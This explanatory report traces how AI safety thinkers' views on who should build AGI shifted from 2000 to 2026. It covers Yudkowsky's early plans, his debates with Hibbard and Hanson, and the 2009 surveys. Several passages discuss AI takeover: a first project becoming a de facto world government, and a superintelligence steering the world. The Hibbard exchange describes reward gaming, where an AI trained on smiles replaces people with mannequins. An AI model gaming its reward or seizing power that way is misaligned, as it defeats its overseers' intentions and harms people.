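# How AI Safety Thinkers Have Changed Their Minds About Who Should Build AGI, 2000 to 2026

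## The question, the people asked and the evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Since about 2000, a growing group of programmers, philosophers and researchers has argued that such a system could cause a catastrophe. It might pursue goals nobody intended and be impossible to stop, or it might give whoever controlled it lasting power over everyone else. People who share this worry have never agreed on who should build AGI. At various times they have favoured a small nonprofit, a university, a company, a government, an international body or nobody at all, and many have changed their minds.

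### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and takeoff

Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many come from the companies that sell the most advanced models, and that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND. One, from the charter of the AI company OpenAI, requires a system to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Another requires it to match the best human experts, and a third requires it to automate AI research itself. Forecasts depend on the definition. In a 2023 survey they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation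 of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

The definition of AGI also matters for the choice of builder. A system that does economically valuable work sounds like a product that a company would make, whereas one that rewrites itself until it surpasses humanity sounds like something no company should own.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines it almost the same way but warns that authors in the field use their terms differently.

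Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals intended for it, but there is large disagreement over whether those should be the goals of its makers or of humanity. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a modest version, in which an aligned system reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Such a system is only as safe as the people giving it tasks, so who builds and controls it still matters after the technical problem is solved. From about 2000 to 2014 the usual term was Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence designed to be benevolent. If a system were benevolent towards everyone, it would matter much less who built it.

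Takeoff is AI's passage from roughly human to far superhuman ability. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts years. The case for a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could then build an even smarter one, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the danger of AI, took up this "intelligence explosion" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He sees the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. Takeoff is fast if each round of improvement makes the next one easier, and it slows down if each round runs into harder problems.

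### The candidates

Six kinds of builder recur in the debate, each with its own attraction.

- A small nonprofit has no shareholders to satisfy, and its founders can pick every colleague for their concern about safety.
- A university gives researchers freedom to choose their problems and exposes their work to outside criticism.
- A company can raise large sums, hire quickly and work under corporate law that already exists.
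- A government or its military can pay for the work, guard it and outlaw rival projects.
- An international body could give many states a share in the result, and so less reason to race one another to it.
- If nobody builds AGI, at least for now, researchers gain time to learn how to align it and the public gains time to decide whether it wants it.

Mixed proposals are common. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under rules set by the host government and sell shares to people and governments around the world. He compares this with an American "Manhattan project", modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and with international projects modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium. He thinks none of these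 models can meet every reasonable demand.

### Three questions that sound like one

The question of who should build AGI is about what would be best, and "nobody" is a possible answer. People often answer a different question instead. Some predict who will build it, and others say who would be the least bad choice if someone is bound to build it.

Marta, an invented programmer, expects in 2016 that a large technology company will build AGI, because only large companies have the computers. She thinks nobody should build it until researchers know how to align it. If somebody is going to build it anyway, she would prefer that an international consortium do it. No such consortium exists, so when a company with a safety team offers her a job, she takes it. She has been consistent throughout, but someone who knew only about the job would count her as a supporter of companies building AGI, and someone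 who had read only her blog would count her as an opponent of AGI.

Bostrom is unusually clear that he is answering the third question. He says the relevant comparison is with models that could realistically be adopted, and he calls it prudent to work out second-best options in case the best proves unattainable. His case for investor-owned companies therefore doesn't show that he thinks they are ideal. Similarly, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) doesn't endorse a project under direct US government control merely by working out what safeguards one would need, and it starts by observing that development takes place mainly in the private sector.

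Much of the disagreement is over whether someone is bound to build AGI. Those who think so focus on who it should be. Others think governments could agree to a moratorium, a halt until stated conditions are met, and see choosing a builder as a distraction or, worse, as help for the people they want to stop.

### Why the answer depends on speed, cost, rivalry and power

In a slow takeoff, legislators, courts, competitors and voters have time to react to what a developer does, so they can make up for some of its faults. In a fast takeoff, they don't have that time. Bostrom compares it to a military campaign, which field commanders have to run because nobody can run it by issuing regulations. The faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the few people in key positions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a working note from a research group that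 studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further. It argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, which would make choosing who builds AGI close to choosing who rules.

Cost determines who can compete to build AGI. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a cluster of cheap computers would be enough. By 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, more than any university computer science department could support. High costs rule out most of the builders that safety thinkers preferred in the early years. They also leave fewer projects to monitor, which makes a ban or a treaty easier to enforce.

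Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut safety work in order to finish first. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), worried that competitors might accept higher levels of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, to move faster. A developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on extra tests and still finish first, but one with a week's lead can spend only a week. The main argument for a single project is that it would reduce this pressure, though it is less clear by how much. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* accepts that a merger would end racing among Western developers, but leaves open whether the United States would then speed up or slow down against China, and whether companies also push one another towards better safety practices.

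The risk of concentrating power is a reason to want several AGI projects. A single project has no close rival to race against, but also none able to check it. In *Clopen AI*, an analysis of how open AI research should be, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) called it justified to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values, and reported that the AI safety community disagreed about openness. People will lean towards one project if they mainly fear a race and towards several if they mainly fear a dictator. An international project might address both fears, if states ever agreed to one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the expected gains to giving the project a monopoly on AGI development while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

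These beliefs together shape who someone thinks should build AGI. Someone who expects a fast takeoff at low cost can reasonably want a small, trusted group to build it first, since somebody careless could otherwise do it just as cheaply. If AGI is very expensive, the small group cannot compete. If takeoff is slow, being first has less effect on the outcome.

### Whose opinions, and where they wrote them down

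In this report, an AI safety thinker is someone who has written about or worked on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including those who went on to run AI companies. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) traces this focus on catastrophe to the first uses of the phrase "AI safety", but argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and others. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes several overlapping communities that have merged into one. Many of their members came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The paper distinguishes this merged community from the "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on harms that AI already causes. Members of the AI ethics community appear in this report mainly as critics.

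Much of the evidence is informal. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* tracks one long-time participant from the Extropians mailing list (1997 to 2003) to SL4, a list about superintelligent AI and similar subjects (2002 to 2008), and from 2009 to the web forum LessWrong. Old list messages help date opinions because each carries the day and minute it was sent, and the replies often record objections. They are a poor guide to what most people thought, because people who enjoyed arguing in public wrote thousands of words and those who quietly disagreed may have written none. Opinion surveys, including those of 2009 and 2011, fill only part of that gap.

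The record is also mostly in English. Chinese scientists contributed to some joint documents, including *The Singapore Consensus*, which had contributors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But that document deliberately leaves out policy research, so it doesn't show whom they would trust to build AGI.

Secrecy has made the public record less complete over time, just as companies have become the main builders. Late in 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced that it would keep its research private by default. Transformer reports that from about 2022 companies such as OpenAI and Google's DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish. Even some published disagreements are incomplete. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*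 gives a critic's notes on a private draft of an OpenAI statement, with parts of the draft blacked out at the request of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The private views of the people with the most say over AGI are often the hardest to establish.

When ten people agree, their views are not always ten independent pieces of evidence. Transformer describes a field that is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and gets money from a small group of donors. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Critics have long complained about the habits of thought that this concentration encourages.

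### How to tell whether an event changed someone's mind

One needs statements by the same person from before and after a book or a product launch to support a claim, made years later, that it changed what that person wanted. The statements must answer the same one of the three questions. One also needs the reasons the person gave, preferably at the time, and has to consider what else could explain the change, such as a new job, a new funder or an institution to defend.

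On 1 January 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged 20, announced *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed reaching superintelligence through open-source development that would start an AI industry, with a target date of 2010. That July he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI. He then added a note to the plan, saying that much of it was obsolete and that the institute did not currently intend to develop AI by an open-source method. In January 2001 he explained on a mailing list why his outlook had changed. He had stopped picturing the whole human race pooling its computers and had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary machines. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked where the project plans and the funding were.

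He certainly changed his mind. Within about a year of the original plan, he said that a technical insight had made the task look small enough for him to do himself. It is less certain that this was the cause, because by then he also had an institute to promote, and founders tend to think well of what they have founded.

Official documents often supply even less. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the mission statements that the institute gave on its tax forms. In 2000 the mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2013 it was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building one was listed last, to be done "as necessary". But the leadership had also changed, and the mission statements include no argument for the new wording.

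A community's prevailing opinion can also shift without anybody changing their mind, if newcomers prefer a different builder. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years.

The table below shows the leading preferences among those who wrote publicly. Some periods overlap because old and new preferences coexisted.

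| Period | Leading preference | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | A small nonprofit builds a Friendly AI first | Few others took the danger seriously, and a small team seemed able to do it |
| 2009–2014 | Continued support for a nonprofit, with growing interest in a joint project | Rivals in an arms race would neglect safety |
| 2010–2018 | New companies and laboratories that promise to put safety first | They could attract money and talent |
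| 2018–2022 | Companies whose charters limit the pursuit of profit | The cost of computing was rising fast |
| 2023–2026 | No single favourite: restrained companies, a national project, an international project or shared ownership, or a moratorium | AGI seemed close, and people disagreed about which danger was worst |

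## 2000 to 2008: A small nonprofit should build it first

### From an industry to a single team

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky did not yet think that a small team could build a superintelligence. He wrote that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" on a realistic budget, so he wanted to spread the work over a whole industry. Volunteers would write the core of the program in the open, as they had written Linux. Businesses would adopt it for unglamorous jobs, starting with finding bugs in other software, and would improve it because doing so was profitable. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the prototype and for the last stage, a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person and keep redesigning itself until it was more intelligent. He pictured one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen staff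 later, with Silicon Valley millionaires eventually providing most of the funding.

He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that AI had to arrive before nanotechnological weapons did. The target of 2010, preferably 2005, was his guess at the deadline for winning that race, and he said it was not a forecast. Nobody has built such weapons since, so the original reason for rushing turned out to be weak, but the related idea that leaving AI unbuilt is also a gamble lasted much longer.

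In the plan, governments were only an obstacle. He wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI, "or evade those regulations if they are successful", and that the open-source project might have to move to Australia or even China. He had once meant to run the final program on computers all over the internet, but he dropped the idea because it would tempt regulators and protesters, and proposed renting a supercomputer instead. He saw an ethical question in leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, but called it "somewhat moot" because everyone would eventually hear about the project.

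The plan shrank within months. In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). A private research team would now design the seed AI, with the open-source industry as a fallback if the problem proved harder than Yudkowsky expected. Timelines shows that until 2006, SIAI's tax forms listed its purpose as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI.

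That September Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the whole project should cost less than a typical large company had spent on Y2K, the repairs that kept computers working when the date changed to 2000. On 24 September he added that he could be "big-time wrong about this". His estimate of the resources needed had fallen as he understood AI better, but he said it might start rising "thirty seconds after the project actually initiates". The largest American companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Y2K, so his comparison allowed for a bigger budget than it may seem to. SIAI never had money on that scale. In its winter 2005 to 2006 fundraiser, the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to a total of $100,000.

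### Why a few people might be enough

Yudkowsky believed that AI research lacked understanding more than money. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length account of how to design a benevolent AI, pictures the intelligence a researcher needs to create AI as a slowly falling line. The line starts far above anyone's ability and sinks as computers get faster, because more computing power makes up for less insight. Existing projects are a row of peaks below the line, and AI arrives when the line touches the highest one.

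Faster computers reduce the intelligence needed to build AI, but not the intelligence needed to make it Friendly, because they don't help anyone work out what benevolence consists of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI Friendly takes a skill of 80, and that building AI takes a skill of 100 today but 5 less each year. A team with a skill of 90 can build AI in two years and is skilled enough to make it Friendly. If that team never starts, a team with a skill of 70 builds AI in six years and cannot make it safe. In this model, delay is dangerous, and a policy that drives the most able people out of the field is even more dangerous.

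Self-improvement then increases the best team's lead. Once a seed AI can improve its own design, its progress no longer depends on the size of its makers' staff or budget. A dozen programmers could determine the outcome by writing the first program able to take over its own development, even though they would never write as much code as Microsoft.

He also thought that such a team would have time to be careful. He estimated that even a project racing to build a superintelligence would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness, so a careless rival would save very little time. He thought this would change if developers had vastly more computing power than they needed. They could then let programs evolve by trial and error instead of designing them, and Friendliness would become the slowest part of the work. In that case, he wrote, humanity might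 survive ten competing first-rank projects, "but not a hundred".

Yudkowsky argued that the small team would not rule the world because the programmers would not be the ones making the decisions. He guessed that a Friendly superintelligence would become something like an operating system for the solar system, letting people do as they liked but intervening when someone tried to harm another person. He preferred this to a world of many independent superintelligences because he thought a murderous one would appear sooner or later. If a single guardian turned out to be a bad idea, he thought a Friendly AI would recognize that and choose something else. The builders' political opinions therefore hardly mattered, but it was extremely important that they be competent.

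The main alternative in 2001 was to give up the technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in *Wired* the year before. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's "we", because he thought that at most the United States and most other countries would ban AI. Computers would keep getting cheaper, which would bring AI within reach of defiant states, then of factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He said that anyone who claimed they could organise a worldwide halt should first try it on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He recommended picking the technology one likes and speeding it up, because every additional supporter helps, whereas a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have won a great deal of political power.

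The argument is coherent, but it was almost entirely armchair reasoning. Nobody had measured how fast the line was falling, or whether people who are good at building AI are also good at making it safe. Yudkowsky himself dropped the estimate that Friendliness would be a small part of the job, and it was the first part of the argument to be abandoned.

### What changed in 2002 and 2003

In the 1990s Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would automatically be moral. He reasoned that if there are moral truths, a mind far cleverer than ours will find them and act on them, and if there are none, nothing of value is at stake. On this view, it matters how soon a superintelligence is built but not who builds it. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a 2008 essay about his younger self, attributes the error to "a mysterious view of morality".

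He gave it up slowly. By 2001 he accepted that somebody would have to design benevolence into an AI, but he later judged, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, that he had spent that year finding new justifications for the plan he already had. The break came in late 2002 when, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He credits the insight that an optimising system can be extremely good at steering the world towards a result, whether or not that result is good.

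He concluded that he should stop and say that he was not ready to write code. Other developers told him that if they paused for safety, someone who cared less about it would build AGI first. He admitted that he used to say the same, but now replied that he was not "being graded on a curve", since even the best project in the world might not be good enough to avoid killing everyone.

These essays are Yudkowsky's recollections from six years later, and he wrote them partly to teach readers how to admit a mistake. But documents from the time support their main point. In June 2001 he treated Friendliness as a small addition to the programming. In May 2003 he wrote that finding a model of Friendly AI that works "is very hard" and that his own account was incomplete. SIAI cancelled its programming language, Flare, in 2003. In April of that year he told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed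 "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book about rationality. As far as the record shows, he changed his mind because of an argument rather than any outside event.

It changed his mind about how hard the task was, but not about who should do it. SIAI's stated purpose from 2007 still began with developing a safe AGI, and building one became a last resort only in 2013. Wei Dai had suggested in 2004 that the institute might do more good by publicising the danger, as he recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised a practical objection in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to be the first to build AGI. Another reader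 replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is true, but it doesn't answer Legg's objection, because SIAI's strategy needed a team that was both the most careful and the first.

### The argument with Bill Hibbard

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, thought that SIAI had left out politics. He was criticizing section 4.2.1 of *Creating Friendly AI* (6.2.1 in the later PDF), where Yudkowsky had predicted that if anyone got Congress to regulate AI, the rules would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky argued that legislators would like requirements that sound absolute, such as unbreakable laws for robots, and that no court could check the properties that matter. He compared this to a law ordering programmers to write modular code. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would obey by writing code that only looked modular.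 He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted on 9 May, Hibbard (2003) answered that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He agreed that individuals would have the breakthrough ideas and that many would want to serve humanity. But they would publish or sell the ideas, or would already be working for a wealthy organisation, or a government would seize their research, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Corporations would design their AIs to make profits, and governments would design theirs to gain political and military power. He thought only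 a strong public movement could get governments to make these organisations protect everybody's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as other agencies do for cars and household chemicals.

Hibbard was right, and early, about who would own the machines. The leading models of the 2020s are trained in data centres that cost billions of dollars. He also expected the dangerous systems to be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, which fairly describes the chatbots that a few large companies now run.

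Yudkowsky replied within hours. He feared accidents far more than selfishness. He wrote that people who thought the main issue was who gets to tell AIs what to do would fail to take over the world but might destroy it, because the AI would not do what they thought they had told it to. He argued that anyone who understood enough to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represented all humanity, and would be too wise to want anything else, so there was "nothing to fight over". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) later described the objective he had in mind, roughly that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He also addressed the concern about selling out, writing that SIAI was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price".

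He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all:

1. AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals.
2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory.
3. There is no rapid self-improvement and no "first" AI, since everyone's systems improve at about the same rate.
4. Giving an AI whatever morality one likes is easy.
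5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. The conflict of interest between society and the developers matters more than how competent the developers are.

The first three assumptions describe the AI industry of the 2020s better than Yudkowsky's picture does, although computing power is not the only factor and the third assumption could still prove wrong. He was right about the fourth and fifth, since no one can yet specify a model's values exactly or determine them by inspecting the finished system. The sixth remains a matter of opinion, but there turned out to be plenty to fight over. Companies have enough control over their models to decide whom they serve and what they refuse, even without the mastery Yudkowsky thought anyone would need.

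He also made a prediction that has held up better than the strategy he was defending. He wrote that the largest computers were dangerous because people who did not understand what they were doing might "brute-force AI given truly insane amounts of computing power". Developers later got their results largely by training ever larger systems whose inner workings they could not explain. But brute force favours whoever can pay for the computers. If AI were to come that way, Hibbard was right about who would own it, and a small nonprofit with excellent ideas had a much poorer chance than either the plan or the falling line suggested.

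On 26 May Yudkowsky asked Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce it, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried it. He said no supporter of regulation had yet managed this. Three days later, Hibbard warned that he had no experience of law enforcement, then proposed that any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations a second must have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. He suggested setting N at 10^15 and exempting harmless uses.

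He offered two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Manufacturers would have to fit every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit with a mechanism that shuts it down if someone links it into a large cluster without an inspection certificate. The police would recruit informers to find illegal projects. Under the milder version, private teams could also get licences, and inspectors would work inside those teams. In both cases, treaties would ban military use, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

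Hibbard had met the challenge, at least on enforcement. Computing thresholds, controls on chips, licences and an agency modelled on atomic energy regulators all became standard proposals once governments took an interest in AI, and some became law. His proposed limit of 10^15 operations a second is outdated, since a single specialised chip now exceeds it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead set a threshold for the total computing used to train a model, 10^25 operations. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need about 300 years to reach that total.

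Hibbard's requirement itself was much weaker. He wanted experts in human behaviour to train AI to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky pointed out that a drug that made everybody euphoric would meet this requirement, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with the right expressions. The system would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent system would learn that happiness comes from things like family life, freedom and friends. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice delighted him, and that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

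Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. A clever system might well understand what Hibbard meant by happiness without wanting it, because the training would reward it for smiles. Researchers have since found many systems that earn their reward in ways their designers never intended. A regulator who enacted Hibbard's rule would have made a dangerous design compulsory, as predicted in section 4.2.1. But this is an argument against writing technical requirements into law too early, and it does not apply to the inspectors or the chip controls. Although Yudkowsky said he did not go in for regulation, he added that if he did, he would ban Hibbard's method of training, and such a ban is also a regulation.

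By then the two men were arguing about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or SIAI. Neither had really answered the other, because Yudkowsky was talking about whether voters and legislators can solve a technical problem, and Hibbard about whether anyone may take such a risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it.

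Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who became SIAI's director of research in 2007, had already written on 23 May that the key division was between people who expected a soft takeoff and people who thought a hard one was reasonably likely, after a radical insight in the design of one system. Regulation and careful peer review could matter if true AI comes gradually, but a hard takeoff leaves no time for them. He expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

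Hibbard more or less accepted this. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, with years or decades more before the Singularity, and he thought regulating the AI research of 2003 would do more harm than good. He predicted that once machines began to surprise people, frightened voters would demand action, and politicians would refuse to allow unregulated AI, just as they refused to allow unregulated nuclear power. That forecast was too confident, since governments have so far regulated AI much more lightly than nuclear reactors. He also ruled out prohibition, which he thought was technically impossible and politically unlikely. In 2003 neither of them thought that leaving AGI unbuilt was a serious option.

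Hibbard's timing has held up better than Yudkowsky's. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky told the economist Bryan Caplan that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it was still continuing two years after an AI could pass as human in an hour of unrestricted conversation, whichever human ability the questioner chose to probe. It is debatable whether any system has passed a test that strict, but language models have approached it publicly over several years, and legislators have had time to react.

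Goertzel's diagnosis is incomplete, because a hard takeoff would make regulation useless only once the takeoff had begun. Hibbard's chip controls and inspectors would work before then, and would be even more valuable if there were no second chance.

### Local and majoritarian strategies

In May 2006, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether SIAI meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked, who except a government could enforce SIAI's design?

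Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter on AI in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* comes closest to an answer. He sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as legislators, voters or countries, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so a single defector can make it fail.

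He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he argued, but vastly easier than bringing about global political change. A political movement takes decades, depends on luck and on events nobody controls, and may fail even if its founders devote their lives to it. Such movements look more promising than they are because history books seldom mention the ones that failed.

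An easy strategy is no use if it doesn't solve the problem. Which kind of strategy would solve it depends on what the first powerful AIs can do.

| Can one dangerous AI cause a catastrophe? | What can Friendly AIs do? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| No | One of them, working with human institutions, can hold off all the dangerous ones | Somebody builds one Friendly AI (easy local) |
| No | A majority of them can protect people from a dangerous minority | Most developers build Friendly AIs (majoritarian) |
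| Yes, if it comes first | The first one, if Friendly, can prevent later disasters | The first AI is Friendly (difficult local) |
| Yes, even if Friendly AIs exist | None of them can stop people building more | Every developer succeeds every time (unanimous) |

Laws make sense in the majoritarian case. Governments could require researchers to publish their plans for Friendliness, or penalise those whose AIs do damage, and the world could survive a few failures. Yudkowsky thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so he placed the world in the third row. Somebody would have to get Friendly AI right on the first attempt, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. He considered the fourth row hopeless but improbable.

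He was not certain of this, so he compared the consequences of being wrong. If he prepared for a sharp jump and none came, the technical work would still be useful and he could switch to persuading the majority. People who prepared for gradual growth and got a sharp jump instead would have no second chance. That is a good reason for somebody to work on the hardest case, but a weaker one for neglecting politics, because laws and treaties take decades and it would be too late to start on them after discovering that takeoff is slow.

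Classifying a task as "local" also does not settle who should build AGI, because it means only that one group can finish the task without persuading everybody else. A secret military laboratory could be that group, and so could a company with a $5 billion computer. The chapter gives reasons to think that one project might decide the outcome, and reasons to want that project to be careful. To conclude that a small nonprofit should build AGI, one also has to believe that insight matters more than hardware, and Hibbard had challenged him on that point.

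### Could one team outrun the world?

Yudkowsky's strategy depended on one project being able to get far ahead of everyone else. In late 2008 he defended this possibility against the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the cycle until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

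Hanson compared this with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and gathered a skilled team to do it. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought this team was as well placed as any in history to pull far ahead of its competitors. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and that these usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

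Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was missing its most important part. A better text editor helps an engineer write, but the engineer who designs the next editor has the same brain as before. An AI that improves its own design also improves the designer. He called this property "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further progress, and he thought it explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not. Hanson did not see why AIs should gain more from their own earlier successes than teams of people with tools do.

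At the end of the debate, Yudkowsky set out his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected a well-designed mind to need so little data that "a small pool of programmer-teachers" could supply enough of it at first. A project that can teach its AI in-house does not need millions of customers or the whole internet. The language models of the 2020s instead learned from a large part of everything people have written.

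Hanson also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. It widens if early wins help a firm win again, or if success depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors can copy one another, share standards, supply one another with parts or own large shares in one another, and if antitrust law stops a few firms from winning too much. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread widely mainly because information leaked more easily than it had earlier in history. He concluded that anyone afraid of one competitor dominating all the others should encourage the things that narrow the gap. Yudkowsky accepted the list after Hanson reworded part of the post, but he objected to treating dominance as the danger. He argued that a mind much more powerful than any other could still be perfectly Friendly if it didn't want to hurt people or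 order them about.

The two views lead to nearly opposite advice. If Hanson is right, there should be many builders, trading with one another and copying one another's methods under ordinary law, and a private team that hoards its insights to finish first makes matters worse to the extent that it succeeds. If Yudkowsky is right, spreading the technology gives more people the chance to make the first fatal mistake, so everything depends on how careful the leading builder is.

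No AI project has yet broken away from the rest of the economy. Several companies compete at the front. They hire one another's staff, reproduce one another's results, often within months, and depend on suppliers all over the world. So far this is much closer to what Hanson predicted, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, whose claim was about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. The companies nearest to that point are large and commercial, and neither side of the debate offered much reason to expect otherwise. Yudkowsky did say he would be "highly skeptical" of an UberTool company that pitched itself to investors by talking about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a tool would not act that way.

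## 2009 to 2014: Surveys, arms-race models and the case for a joint project

Most of the early arguments about who should build AGI came from a few people with strong opinions. In 2009 and 2011, researchers surveyed attendees at two conferences and included a question about who builds AGI among many about dates and methods.

### Two small surveys

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people who attended AGI-09, a conference of AGI researchers held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others led research at small organisations or worked for technology firms. All but four of the 21 did AI research. They separately estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, were built by an open-source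 project, by the US military or by a for-profit company.

Four of them put that chance above 60% whoever the builder was. Seventeen of the 21 gave different figures depending on the builder. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a later summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that the organisers found no consensus on which builder was the most dangerous. The comments suggest that this was partly because several participants worried mainly about the AGI itself, while others worried about what its owners would do with it.

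The organisers also asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year, though a typing error meant that some participants read $1 billion. The predicted dates moved by only a few years. In the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) stress that participants were especially sceptical of spending huge sums on a few approaches. Several preferred modest grants for many groups to a "Manhattan Project", and some thought that heavy funding would slow the work by turning scholars into administrators. Yudkowsky had believed in 2001 that AI lacked insight more than money, and many professional AI researchers evidently agreed. They were mistaken about the systems that followed, which improved largely because companies spent enormous sums on computing.

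Twenty-one people is a very small sample, and people who attend a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than most researchers do. The Turing test is also ambiguous. The organisers told participants who asked to assume an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one, but the others may have had an easier test in mind.

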